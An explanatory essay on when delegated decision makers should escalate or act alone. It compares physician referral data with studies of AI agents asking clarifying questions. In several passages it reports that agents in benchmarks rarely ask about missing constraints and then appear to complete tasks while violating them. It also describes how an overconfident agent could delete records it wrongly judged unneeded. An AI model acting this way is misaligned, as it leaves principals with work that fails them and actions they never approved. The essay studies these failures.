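# Why delegated decision makers ask too much or too little: evidence from physician referral and from AI agents

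## What it means to delegate a decision and to ask

To delegate is to let someone else decide on your behalf. Patients let doctors choose their tests, and computer users increasingly hand whole tasks to AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions as well as answer questions. The *principal* is the person or organization for whom the decision is made, and the *delegate* is the person or machine that makes it.

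A delegate must first choose whether to decide alone or escalate. *Escalation* means passing the decision, or a question needed for it, to someone with more knowledge or authority. *Over-escalation* is asking when acting alone would have served the principal better, and *under-escalation* is acting alone when asking would have served the principal better.

Suppose a man of fifty tells his family doctor that his chest has hurt since the morning. The cause is probably harmless. In *Chest pain in primary care*, a study of 1,212 patients in German general practice, pain from the chest wall accounted for 46.6% of cases and coronary heart disease for 14.8%. The doctor's main worry is acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart that includes heart attacks. According to *Ruling out acute coronary syndrome in primary care*, the protocol of a Dutch trial, this syndrome is the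 cause in 4% to 7% of patients who see a family doctor about chest pain, and the doctor has only symptoms and signs to go on. Sending the man to hospital takes up his day, exposes him to the risks of tests he probably does not need and adds to crowding in the emergency department. Sending him home will be safe for his heart about nineteen times in twenty.

Suppose a small firm asks a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software, to build a booking system. The specification lists the screens and features but not which database to use. (Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the choice of database as an example in the documentation for its agent software.) The agent can stop and ask, and the answer may take a minute or a night. It can also pick a common database and carry on, which often works. But if the firm already keeps its customer records in another system, the agent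 will have built a lot of software around the wrong database.

Both the doctor and the AI agent have options between deciding alone and handing the decision over. The doctor can record the heart's electrical activity, or ask the patient to come back tomorrow. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses agents that can search existing records for a missing requirement, continue with work that does not depend on it, or ask a human who serves several agents at once. *AgentHabit* (2026), a classification of agents' behaviour on everyday tasks, distinguishes between agents that flag an assumption and proceed on it, and agents that treat the assumption as fact. Flagging an assumption is a weak form of escalation, since the principal can still object.

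The outcome of a single case does not show whether a delegate asks too much or too little. According to the Dutch protocol, GPs refer about 40% to 70% of their chest pain patients to hospital, and only 10% to 20% of those referred turn out to have acute coronary syndrome. Many of the other referrals may still have been right, because the GP could not tell which patients had it. The decision whether to ask should be judged by what the delegate could have known at the time. How sure a delegate should be before acting alone depends on how burdensome it is to ask and how harmful it is to be wrong.

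### Referral and gatekeeping

A *referral* is a doctor's decision to send a patient to a specialist or a hospital. In many health systems, patients need a referral to get there. *Gatekeeping or Provider Choice for Sustainable Health Systems?*, a literature review, describes gatekeeping as the process by which primary care doctors authorise access to specialists, hospital care and diagnostic tests. A doctor who does this is a *gatekeeper*. Blinkenberg, Hetlevik and colleagues (2022) note in *Reasons for acute referrals to hospital from general practitioners and out-of-hours doctors* that Norway requires a referral even in emergencies, although about a third of acute admissions there in 2014 bypassed this requirement.

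The obvious purpose of gatekeeping is to keep hospitals free for the patients who need them. *Shared decision making between patient and GP about referrals from primary care* adds an economic argument. Specialists know much more than patients about which treatments are worth having, and could use that advantage to create demand for their own services. A GP, who knows more than the patient, can act as a check on them. A gatekeeper therefore works for two principals, the patient and whoever pays for everybody's care, and a referral that suits one may not suit the other.

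*Family Physicians' Referral Decisions* (Forrest, Nutting and colleagues, 2002) gives a detailed account of how often American family doctors refer patients, and why. In 87 practices across 31 states, staff logged every visit to 141 family physicians over 15 consecutive working days, mostly in 1998, along with every new referral, and the physicians filled in a questionnaire about the referrals they made. The study is named after the Ambulatory Sentinel Practice Network (ASPN), a group of practices that took part in research together, but only 41% of the physicians belonged to it. The researchers also recruited through regional research networks, an association of medical group practices and the wider community of primary care doctors. Of 34,519 visits, 5.1% led to a referral. The rate varied greatly with the patient's problem. It was 1.9% for middle-ear infection and 45.7% for gallstones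 or an inflamed gallbladder.

The doctors could tick several reasons for each referral and ticked 1.8 on average. The most common reason, ticked for 52% of referrals, was to get a specialist's advice on diagnosis, treatment or both. Doctors wanted the specialist to direct surgical care in 38% of referrals and medical care in 26%. Patients had requested 14% of the referrals, but their request was the only reason in about 1%. Doctors cited medicolegal concerns in 2.9% and shortage of time in 1.6%.

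These are the doctors' own explanations, and a doctor may be less willing to report fear of a lawsuit than a need for advice. The answers also depend on the options offered. In *Examining the variation in GPs' referral practice* (Ringberg, Fleten and Førde, 2014), 44 Norwegian GPs rated nine possible reasons for 595 referrals. They rated medical necessity as relevant in 93% of the referrals, patient preference in 43.7%, and the wish to avoid overlooking anything in 27.5%. The American study did not offer that last reason as an option.

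The American physicians were volunteers, but on comparable visits they referred patients about as often as family doctors in a national survey did. A more serious limitation is that the study excluded patients whom doctors sent to an emergency department or admitted directly to hospital, so the man with chest pain might not appear in it. The 5% figure is also old. A team at Harvard Medical School found that the share of American outpatient visits ending in a referral, across all kinds of doctor, rose from 4.83% to 9.29% in the decade to 2009.

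### What an AI agent is and how it can ask

An AI agent is built around a model, a large neural network whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

In *pretraining*, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting that data. Over weeks or months of computing, the model learns language, facts and a broad range of skills.

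In *preference training*, people choose which of the model's answers they prefer, and the algorithm makes similar answers more likely. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

*Reinforcement learning* is the general technique in which a model tries something, receives a score, and changes to score higher. For mathematics and coding, the score often comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Any score, rating or example that changes a model's behaviour during training is a *training signal*.

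A model becomes an agent when software called a *harness* gives it tools and runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, and the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages.

The harness also determines whether and how the agent can ask. In Anthropic's agent software, the model can call a tool that asks the user one to four multiple-choice questions and pauses the work until the user answers. If a developer restricts the agent to a list of tools that omits this one, the agent cannot ask clarifying questions this way. A harness can also limit when the agent asks. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test of coding agents that build software from incomplete requirements, the agent may question a simulated client over several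 rounds, but only before it starts to build.

A request for approval, by contrast, comes from the harness. When the model proposes an action such as deleting files, the harness halts it until the user agrees, unless a rule has already allowed or forbidden it. The pause results from someone's settings, so an observer can learn little from it about how readily the model itself asks.

An agent can also hand a case over to staff. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent that finds conflicting evidence can declare that it is abstaining and give a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence or a limit on its authority. The software then escalates the case to the right person or group. The protocol also lets agents ask smaller questions during a task. If a customer has two active orders and mentions cancelling only one, the support agent can ask staff about it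 and use a default answer if nobody replies in time.

### Lack of skill, information or authority

A delegate may need to escalate because it lacks skill, lacks information that only the principal has, or lacks authority. These problems need different remedies. A doctor who cannot identify a rash needs a dermatologist, and asking the patient more questions may not help. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to give Sarah a bonus. More skill would not help the agent determine which Sarah the user meant or how much to pay her. Even with these details, the agent may still lack permission to pay the bonus.

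Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian say an agent should pause when it meets one of three kinds of gap. In a specification gap, a required detail is missing. In a verification gap, the agent cannot confirm the state of things, such as whether its last action worked. In an authority gap, nobody has approved a binding or high-impact step. They deliberately base the need to pause on the operation's requirements, not on the model's general confidence. This makes the pause easier to enforce, but it does not cover an agent that has all the details and permissions and is bad at the task.

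Family doctors refer mostly because they lack skill, in a broad sense that includes training and practice. The main reasons that Forrest and colleagues collected were to get advice and to have a specialist manage the problem. Doctors also asked for help where they had little experience or where it was no longer enough. They handed over medical management more often for uncommon problems than for common ones (38.5% of referrals against 25.4%), and they referred common problems more often because a treatment had already failed (13.6% against 3.8%). Surgery is a mixed case, because a family doctor usually has neither the training nor the permission to operate. Reasons that concern authority alone were rare, with insurers' guidelines figuring in 1% of referrals and administrative renewals in 2%.

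Coding agents stop for other reasons. Anthropic had its Claude model classify why its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. In 35% of the stops the agent offered the user a choice between approaches, in 21% it asked for diagnostic information or test results, and in 13% it tried to clarify a vague request. These stops, 69% of the total, are mainly requests for information. Another 23% concern authority, because the agent lacked credentials or access (12%) or needed approval before an action (11%). None of the listed reasons is simply a lack of skill, but a lack of skill may explain some of the stops to offer a choice, since an agent with better technical judgement might not need to offer one.

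Agents often fail to ask about the things they should ask about. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On tasks that called for an action, agents asked in 78% of the cases where the user wanted to review first, mostly for confirmation, and in 16% of those where the user had told them to act. They were much worse at noticing missing information. On tasks that called for finding information, where users left most unsaid, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% concerned a requirement the user had omitted, and 53% concerned one the user had already stated.

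In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks with complete instructions and wrote versions in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. They then ran five models in four harnesses. When the instructions left out the constraints, such as which data the agent must not open, agents finished 77.5% of runs, as many as with full instructions, but none of those runs kept to the missing constraints. Agents also rarely asked when constraints were unclear. These results show that an agent can appear to finish the job while failing its principal. They don't show that agents tend to break rules, because the agents hadn't been told the missing ones.

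Part of the contrast between doctors and agents comes from what researchers count. Doctors ask patients questions throughout a consultation, and researchers don't count these as referrals. An agent's question to its user is more like one of these questions than like a referral. A referring doctor turns to a third party with more expertise, while a coding agent's user may have less technical knowledge than the agent.

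### Why physician referral is the best-studied human case

Doctors make the same kind of decision over and over, and health systems record what happens next. Few other delegates leave a record of both why they asked and what the answer was. Blinkenberg and colleagues linked practically all of Norway's GP and out-of-hours contacts in 2017 (14.5 million and 1.4 million) to the hospital register. Hospital admission followed 10% of GP contacts and 37% of out-of-hours contacts recorded as unspecified chest pain. The GP figure is far below the Dutch 40% to 70%, no doubt partly because the Norwegian study included follow-up visits and counted only hospital stays of more than 24 hours. Among the 19,546 patients whom doctors referred with chest pain or closely related symptoms, 36% left hospital with no diagnosis beyond pain in the throat or chest, and 12% had had a heart attack.

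Doctors also vary widely in how often they refer. Physicians in the ASPN study made between 0 and 3.9 referrals per full working day, and Ringberg and colleagues describe the variation between GPs as partly unexplained. Researchers can test what makes a delegate ask more or less by comparing doctors who see similar patients but work under different rules, payments and legal risks. Under-escalation mostly goes undetected without records that follow patients after the visit. The Norwegian registers track each person under a single identifier, so researchers can in principle find a patient whom a doctor sent home and a hospital admitted the following week.

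## The threshold: when asking is worth its cost

Suppose a delegate has a chance p of being right if it acts alone. Let c be what a question costs the principal and w what an error costs. Assume for now that a right action costs nothing and that asking always brings the right answer. Asking then costs c for certain. Acting alone costs w whenever the delegate is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, so on average it costs (1 − p)w. Asking is cheaper when

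c < (1 − p)w, which rearranges to p < 1 − c/w.

The delegate should ask when the chance of being right is below 1 − c/w, the *escalation threshold*. *Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the rule in this form for AI agents and proves that no other threshold has a lower average cost, provided the agent judges its own chances correctly.

If an error is four times as bad as asking a question, the confidence threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. A coding agent that is 70% sure which database the firm wants should ask, because the expected harm is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 from guessing and 1 from asking. At 80%, the expected harm from guessing falls to 0.8, so the agent should carry on even though it will be wrong one time in five. If an error is ten times as bad as a question, the threshold rises to 90%. If an error is no worse than a question, the threshold is zero and the agent should never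 ask.

The man with chest pain has a 95% chance of being safe at home, so the family doctor should refer him if missing an acute coronary syndrome is more than twenty times as bad as the burden of a referral.

The rule is much older than AI agents. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) credits it to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a program that sorts inputs into categories should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, so the program should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. The paper also points out that the rule can be applied without knowing the program's exact chance of being right. The program should answer whether it is 88% or 96% sure, since both are above 80%.

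Pauker and Kassirer brought thresholds of this kind to a wide medical readership in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Doctors usually state them as a probability of disease, which reverses the scale. A doctor who refers patients at a 3% risk of cancer instead of 5% asks more often, so their escalation threshold is 97% instead of 95%.

### When the answer is unreliable, partial or late

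Specialists and users make mistakes too. If the person asked is right with probability q, asking costs c plus an average of (1 − q)w from wrong answers, and the threshold becomes q − c/w. With q = 0.9 and an error four times as costly as a question, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this version for a small model that can hand a problem to a larger one.

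*CAPTURE* (2026) reaches the same rule for an agent that asks its user, but only for answers that are equally likely to be wrong in either direction. A user who approves everything out of habit breaks this assumption, because the approval is right only when the agent's plan is right. q must also fit the case, since a specialist who is right nine times in ten overall may do much worse on the cases that puzzle family doctors. If q drops to 75%, the threshold drops to 50%. The delegate could do that well on a yes-or-no decision by tossing a coin, so asking would never be worthwhile.

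In all these versions, a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of being right by more than c/w, which is 25 points in the running example. This rule also covers questions that only narrow the options. Suppose the coding agent has a 40% chance of picking the right database, and asking whether the firm already keeps customer records somewhere would raise that to 60% on average. The gain is only 20 points, so the question is not worth asking by itself, even though 40% is far below the 75% threshold. But if a second question would then identify the right database with certainty, asking both is worthwhile, because together they cost 2 and save 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. An agent that considers one question at a time would wrongly reject the first.

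Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an agent that works this way. Before each question, it estimates how much the possible answers would improve its final choice, subtracts the cost of asking, and stops when no question is worth more than it costs. They compared it with simpler rules in a guessing game where identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. Fixed confidence thresholds needed retuning whenever the cost of a question changed. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the new method beat the best tuned alternative when a question cost 0.01 to 0.05 points. At 0.10, a plain 50% confidence threshold did better (2.28 against 1.38). At 0.20, the method scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0, so the agent was still asking questions that cost more than they gained, possibly because it relied on the model's own probability estimates,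 which were poor for diagnosis.

A question has no value of this kind if its answer could not change what the delegate does, however unsure the delegate is. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes one exception, for answers that give the agent permission it lacked.

Waiting for an answer adds to c, as when a coding agent sits idle overnight. Asking later also makes the answer less useful, because the agent has already done some of the work based on a guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this loss of usefulness on 84 tasks with a missing detail. They stopped the agents from asking and supplied the detail at fixed points in the work. On one set of short tasks, agents that never learned a missing goal succeeded at least once in three tries 40% of the time. Agents that learned it 10% of the way through did so 78% of the time, almost as often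 as agents with full instructions (80%). Agents that learned it 30% of the way through did so 50% of the time, which means about three quarters of the benefit was lost.

Delays in supplying missing inputs, such as which data source to use, did less harm at first, but agents did worse when they got the inputs 90% of the way through than when they never got them (25% against 33%). These percentages are rough, because each kind of detail was tested on only 5 to 28 pairs of model and task. Under the rule, if half the loss from a wrong guess can no longer be recovered, an answer can prevent only the other half, so the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. An agent whose doubts stay the same can therefore be right to ask at the start and right to carry on without asking later.

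### Private costs

So far, c and w have been the principal's costs. A delegate responds to its own *private costs*, which can be quite different. A doctor may spend twenty minutes arranging a referral or face a lawsuit over a missed diagnosis. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalents are the scores it receives in training for asking and for failing.

Suppose again that the principal loses 1 from a question and 4 from an error, so the right threshold is 75%. A delegate that loses 1 from asking and 20 from an error will use a threshold of 95%. It will ask unnecessarily whenever its chance of being right is between 75% and 95%. At 85%, for example, the principal loses 1 because the delegate asks, but would lose 0.6 on average if the delegate acted alone.

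Now suppose the delegate loses as much by asking as by failing, as when a test of AI agents gives no marks for either. Then c/w is 1 for the delegate, its threshold is 0%, and it never asks. It will guess even with a 10% chance of being right, because only a guess can score. At those odds, the principal loses an average of 3.6 from a guess, compared with 1 from a question.

The delegate's threshold depends only on the ratio of its private cost of asking to its private cost of error. A delegate with costs of 0.2 for a question and 4 for an error also uses a 95% threshold. A delegate that asks too often therefore does not necessarily dread mistakes, since its cost of asking may simply be too low. It will ask exactly when it should if it bears the same fraction of each of the principal's costs, even if that fraction is only a tenth. A gatekeeper's two principals may want different thresholds,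 because a patient who pays nothing for a referral will want a higher one than the insurer who pays for it.

In *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease*, Winkler, Gerlach and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine German family doctors about 26 patients to look for such influences. One doctor had cardiologists' personal phone numbers and got urgent appointments immediately. Another did not know the local cardiologist and said of trying to phone, "It costs me time, it costs me effort." That doctor added that patients had to travel and take time off. This part of the burden fell on the patient, who is the principal, so it was a proper reason to refer less.

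A third doctor had seen a nurse who complained of back pain. An electrocardiogram showed a heart attack, and the nurse later died. The doctor had made no mistake but afterwards sent patients to hospital on the slightest suspicion. Winkler and colleagues treat this as a change in the doctor's threshold, but the doctor may also have come to think heart attacks more likely in such patients. Interviews with nine volunteers can suggest why doctors refer, but they can't separate these explanations or show how large the effects are.

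### Misjudged confidence and risk aversion

The rule compares the threshold with the delegate's true chance of being right, but the delegate can only estimate that chance. *Calibration* is how closely a decision maker's confidence matches how often it is right. A delegate that is always ten points too confident believes its chance is 80% when it is really 70%, so with a threshold of 75% it acts when it should ask. It asks only when its true chance is below 65%, as a well-calibrated delegate with a threshold of 65% would. With the same 75% threshold, a delegate that is always ten points underconfident behaves as if its threshold were 85%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the average cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

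The bias often varies from case to case, so the principal can't always cancel it with a single adjustment, such as telling the overconfident delegate to use a threshold of 85%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated that the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini model was 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%. Yet its confidence was 38 points too low on one group of loan decisions and 27 points too high on one group of decisions about toxic comments. Moving a single threshold to correct one of these errors would make the other worse. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best rule when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category of input, which helps when the errors depend on the category.

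A worse problem arises when the delegate is confidently wrong in cases that look like its successes. Shaikh simulated this by disguising up to 30% of the small model's failures as successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of problems handed to the larger model fell from 47% to 37%. No threshold could have recovered those cases, because the delegate lacked discrimination, the ability to tell which cases need escalation.

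To separate each model's confidence from its threshold for escalating, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju first told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be in each kind of case, and recorded how often the models escalated at each level of accuracy. This showed each model's threshold, which varied widely. The researchers then withheld the accuracy figures, which showed each model's own estimate of its accuracy.

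*Risk aversion* is a dislike of spread in outcomes, which is different from both high private costs and underconfidence. In the running example, acting alone at 80% confidence costs 0.8 on average, but the actual cost is either 0 or 4, while asking always costs 1. A risk-averse delegate may prefer the certain 1, even if it agrees with the principal about every cost and judges its chances perfectly. One simple model squares each cost, so that a question counts as 1 and an error as 16. This raises the threshold from 75% to about 94%.

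A delegate that doesn't dislike spread but faces a private penalty of 16 for an error would have the same threshold, so a researcher can't tell the two apart just from how often each one asks. The researcher would need other evidence, such as each delegate's choices between gambles with the same average but different spreads. Lowering the penalty to the error's true size would correct only the delegate with the inflated penalty, because the one that dislikes spread already faces the right penalty.

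### Costs that nobody can state

Doctors have no common unit for weighing a wasted day in hospital against a missed cancer. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that, despite several attempts, researchers have not agreed on the best way to determine the threshold for treating a patient. AI researchers can avoid this problem in tests. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses planning problems in which software calculates exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision, but users seldom bring problems of that kind.

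A firm can limit errors or questions instead of estimating how bad each one is. Franc and colleagues study two classifiers that can decline cases. One must keep its average loss on the cases it decides below a set level while declining as few as possible. The other must decide a set share of cases with as little loss as possible. They prove that both should use the same kind of rule as Chow's and decline the cases where the expected loss is above some cutoff. A firm that wants its agent to ask about no more than a tenth of its decisions therefore doesn't need to estimate c or w. If all errors are equally serious, the agent should ask about the tenth it is least sure of.

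Any such limit still implies a judgement about the downsides of asking and of not asking. Horvitz made this point in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* about thresholds that users or designers set directly. NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, generally recommends urgent referral when at least 3% of people with a given set of symptoms have cancer. Under the rule, this threshold implies that failing to refer someone with cancer is about 33 times as bad as making an urgent referral. NICE's committee agreed on 3% by weighing the financial costs and clinical downsides of referring more people, not by starting from that ratio. An earlier guideline rarely went below 5%, which implies a ratio of 20.

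NICE's exceptions to the 3% threshold fit the reasoning behind it. NICE set a lower but unstated threshold for children and young people, and did not apply the 3% figure to tests that family doctors can routinely order themselves. NICE was still using the figure in April 2026, when *Suspected cancer* added a minimum age of 60 to its advice on unexplained weight loss because a study had found risks of 3% or more from that age. But 3% is an average across everyone with the symptom, some of whom have a much lower risk.

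### Errors that cannot be undone

As w grows, the threshold approaches 100%. It is 99% when an error is a hundred times as bad as asking, and 99.9% when it is a thousand times as bad. Few delegates know their chances of being right that precisely. An agent may be 99.95% sure that nobody needs a set of customer records when its true chance of being right is 95%, and the rule would then let it delete them. For such actions, it is safer for the harness to require approval however confident the agent is.

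The rule also minimises the average cost over many decisions, but a firm that one error would bankrupt has good reason to want less variation in its losses. A delegate that asks more often than the 1 − c/w threshold requires may therefore be serving that firm well. Whether this is over-escalation depends on the principal's attitude to risk, not the delegate's.

Asking can also do irreversible harm. If a patient is having a heart attack, waiting an hour for a cardiologist to call back may be the most harmful choice. The simple rule assumes that asking has the same downside whether or not the delegate would have been right, but here the delay does the most harm when something is wrong with the patient. The doctor has to compare the outcomes of each option directly, and calling an ambulance may be better than either waiting for advice or sending the patient home.

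### Delegates that can investigate first

Many delegates can look for more evidence before they decide whether to ask. Pauker and Kassirer's model accounts for this with two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. A test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result could change the decision. One doctor whom Winkler and colleagues interviewed saw no point in an exercise test before a referral because the cardiologist would do one anyway.

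Horvitz used two thresholds in LookOut, a 1990s Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated how likely the user was to want an appointment in the calendar. The program did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was in the middle range, and acted when it was high. The thresholds could change with the situation. An unwanted action was more annoying if the user was absorbed in other work, so the program should then require a higher probability before acting.

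When evidence arrives gradually, comparing only "ask now" with "finish alone" leads to asking too often, because it ignores the option of gathering more evidence and asking later. In Shaikh's simulation, a small model starts with a 60% chance of solving a problem and gets a new clue about its chances at each of 40 steps. It can hand over at any point to a larger model that is right 90% of the time. Under a rule that ignores the option of asking later, the first threshold is 82.8%, and the small model hands over 62% of problems after a single clue.

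The best policy takes into account the clues still to come. Because one more step is cheap, the small model hands over early only when its chance of success is below a threshold between 2% and 8%. At the last step, where there is nothing more to learn, the threshold rises to 75%. This policy escalated 40% of problems, compared with 68% for the short-sighted rule, and was more accurate (96.0% against 93.4%) and cheaper. The advantage depends on clues being cheap and informative, as they were by design in the simulation. Shaikh also ran a test with two real coding models, but it used one constant threshold and so did not test the benefit of planning ahead.

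## How to tell that a decision maker asks too much or too little

Medical records show how often each doctor refers but not the doctor's escalation threshold, so a high referral rate alone does not show that a doctor asks too much. *Working for Patients*, the British government's White Paper on reforming the National Health Service, cited twentyfold differences between GPs' referral rates as evidence of inefficiency. The Office of Health Economics (1990), a British research organisation, objected that comparing rates cannot show how many referrals are appropriate. It also warned that focusing on high referrers could lead to neglect of the patients whom GPs should have referred but didn't.

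### Differences between patients, and chance

A doctor with many elderly patients should refer more often than one whose patients are mostly students, just as a coding agent should ask more often if its users write vague specifications. In *Variation in general practice referral rate to acute medicine services*, Lyall, Beckett and colleagues (2022) compared how often 88 practices in and around Edinburgh sent patients to hospital for urgent medical assessment. A typical practice in the highest-referring quarter referred patients 2.5 times as often as one in the lowest quarter. Adjusting for patients' age, poverty and a few other factors, such as distance from the hospital, reduced the gap to 2.15 times. Differences between patients may also explain some of the remaining gap, because the study had only averages for each practice's population.

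Doctors with identical patients and habits will still have different referral rates in a small sample. If a doctor refers 5% of patients in the long run, a sample of 100 visits will contain two referrals or fewer about one time in eight, and nine or more about one time in sixteen. In a large group of such doctors, the highest rate could easily be several times the lowest. Moore and Roland (1989), in *How much variation in referral rates among general practitioners*, used a simple model to show that chance could account for a significant part of the twentyfold variation, because most studies had counted few referrals. A substantial part remained unexplained. By 1990, according to the Office of Health Economics, most informed researchers put the real variation at about fourfold.

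In *Variation and statistical reliability of publicly reported primary care diagnostic activity indicators*, Abel, Saunders and colleagues (2017) used far more data, covering almost every general practice in England in 2013. They estimated that chance explained 20% of the variance in how often practices made urgent referrals for suspected cancer. Patients' age and sex explained 40% of the rest. After allowing for both, a practice at the 90th percentile still referred 2.6 times as often as one at the 10th.

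So practices probably differ in how readily they refer similar patients. But this doesn't show which practices refer too many or too few, or whether any do, since a GP with years of training in dermatology can safely refer fewer patients with rashes than a colleague without it.

### Judging the referrals that doctors make

Researchers have also tried to count unnecessary referrals directly, but the count depends on who judges them. The Office of Health Economics describes a study of GP referrals to an orthopaedic clinic in Doncaster. The specialists rated 43% of the referrals as possibly or definitely inappropriate. The GPs thought 11% were unnecessary and said they had made those under pressure from patients. Of the patients, 83% said that seeing the specialist had definitely or probably helped. Their most common reason for wanting to go was reassurance that nothing was seriously wrong,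 which the specialists often did not consider a good use of the clinic.

*Understanding variation in rates of referral among general practitioners*, by Fertig, Roland and colleagues, found that inappropriate referrals were not the main reason rates differed among 31 Cambridge practices, which made between 84 and 208 referrals per 1,000 patients a year. Specialists judged about 10% of a sample of GP referrals to be possibly or definitely inappropriate, and a comparison with local guidelines put the figure at 16%. The team then recalculated the rates as if 15% of all referrals had been removed, all of them from the quarter of practices with the highest rates. Even under this extreme assumption, the difference between the highest and lowest rates shrank only from 2.5-fold to 2.1-fold.

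The Cambridge researchers also asked 21 GPs to consult the guidelines during ordinary consultations. The GPs saw 194 patients with a condition that the guidelines covered and referred 22 of them. They judged that following the guidelines strictly would have prevented two referrals and added six. These numbers are too small to show that guidelines increase referrals, but they give no reason to expect a large decrease.

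A more objective measure is the *conversion rate*, the share of referrals that find the disease. Lyall and colleagues used something similar, the share of referred patients whom the hospital admitted. It was 55% for the highest-referring quarter of practices and 63% for the lowest, and a gap remained after adjustment for the patients' age, poverty and other illnesses. (An earlier study in the Oxford region, which the Office of Health Economics reports, found that hospitals admitted similar shares of patients from high- and low-referring practices.)

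Doctors who refer the most obvious cases first will usually see their conversion rate fall as they refer more, whether or not the additional referrals are worthwhile. To judge those referrals, we need to know how many of the additional patients needed to go. In the Edinburgh data, a typical practice in the lowest quarter for referrals sent about 13 of every 1,000 patients each year, and the hospital admitted about 8 of them. A typical practice in the highest quarter sent about 33, and the hospital admitted about 18. The 20 additional referrals therefore came with about 10 additional admissions. This rough calculation ignores differences between the practices' patients, but it does not suggest that most of the additional referrals were pointless. Lyall and colleagues had no data on patients whom the GPs kept at home, so their study could not detect under-escalation.

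### Testing the borderline cases

Doctors with different referral thresholds still agree about the patients whom every doctor would refer and those whom no doctor would. Therefore, only their decisions about the patients in between can show whose threshold is wrong.

Suppose missing an illness is 20 times as bad as making a referral. By the rule in the previous section, a doctor should refer a patient whose chance of having the illness is above one in 20. The doctor is asking too much if only one in 50 of the borderline patients they refer turns out to have the illness, and too little if one in 10 of the borderline patients they don't refer turns out to have it.

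Two doctors can have the same conversion rate, the share of referred patients who are found to be ill, even if one refers too many patients and the other too few. Suppose each refers 100 patients, of whom 10 are ill. The first doctor's 50 most obvious referrals include nine of the ill patients. The other 50 include only one, so many of them were probably not worth making. The second doctor's 50 less obvious referrals include five ill patients, or one in 10, so this doctor should probably refer more people.

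Patients whom doctors don't refer are harder to study. The Office of Health Economics reports a small attempt in Cambridge. For two weeks, GPs in one group practice identified patients with skin problems whom they did not intend to refer. Researchers set aside the obviously minor complaints and picked 23 patients at random, and a consultant dermatologist saw 22 of them. The dermatologist recommended a change of treatment for 16. Six weeks later, 11 had followed the advice and six reported a definite improvement. Some of the six might have improved anyway, and one practice can't represent the country. But many kinds of delegate could be checked in the same way, by having an expert review a random sample of the decisions that the delegate made alone.

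### Out-of-hours doctors in Norway

National registers allow a much larger search for missed illness. Blinkenberg, Hetlevik and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of variation in out-of-hours doctors’ referral practices*, studied 2.58 million consultations that 5,552 Norwegian doctors held from 2016 to 2018, mainly in the evenings, at night and at weekends. The researchers counted a referral whenever a patient entered hospital as an emergency within 24 hours of the consultation. To compare doctors who worked under the same local conditions, they divided each doctor's referral rate by the rate for the municipality. They then sorted the doctors into four equal groups by this ratio.

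The four groups averaged 65, 94, 117 and 149 referrals per 1,000 consultations. The table compares the lowest and highest groups. Any small mismatch in the last column is due to rounding.

| Per 1,000 consultations | Lowest-referring quarter | Highest-referring quarter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All referrals | 64.7 | 149.0 | 84.3 |
| Heart attack | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Appendicitis | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
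| Blood clot in the lung | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Stroke from a blocked artery | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| These four illnesses together | 3.9 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Chest or throat pain with no disease found | 1.9 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| Abdominal pain with no disease found | 2.6 | 7.1 | 4.5 |

About 84 more referrals came with about four more cases of heart attack, appendicitis, lung clot or stroke, or one for every 22 referrals. If only those four illnesses mattered, the additional referrals would be worthwhile if missing a case were more than 22 times as bad as a referral. The additional referrals presumably also found other serious illnesses, so they would be worthwhile at a lower ratio. For chest pain, the highest group sent in about three more patients with no disease for each additional heart attack.

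These figures are unadjusted, and the high referrers may have seen older or sicker people. The differences became smaller when Blinkenberg and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, previous illness and whether the consultation was at night. For each of the four diagnoses, a patient of a doctor in the highest group was still 1.7 to 1.9 times as likely to enter hospital and receive that diagnosis as a patient of a doctor in the lowest group.

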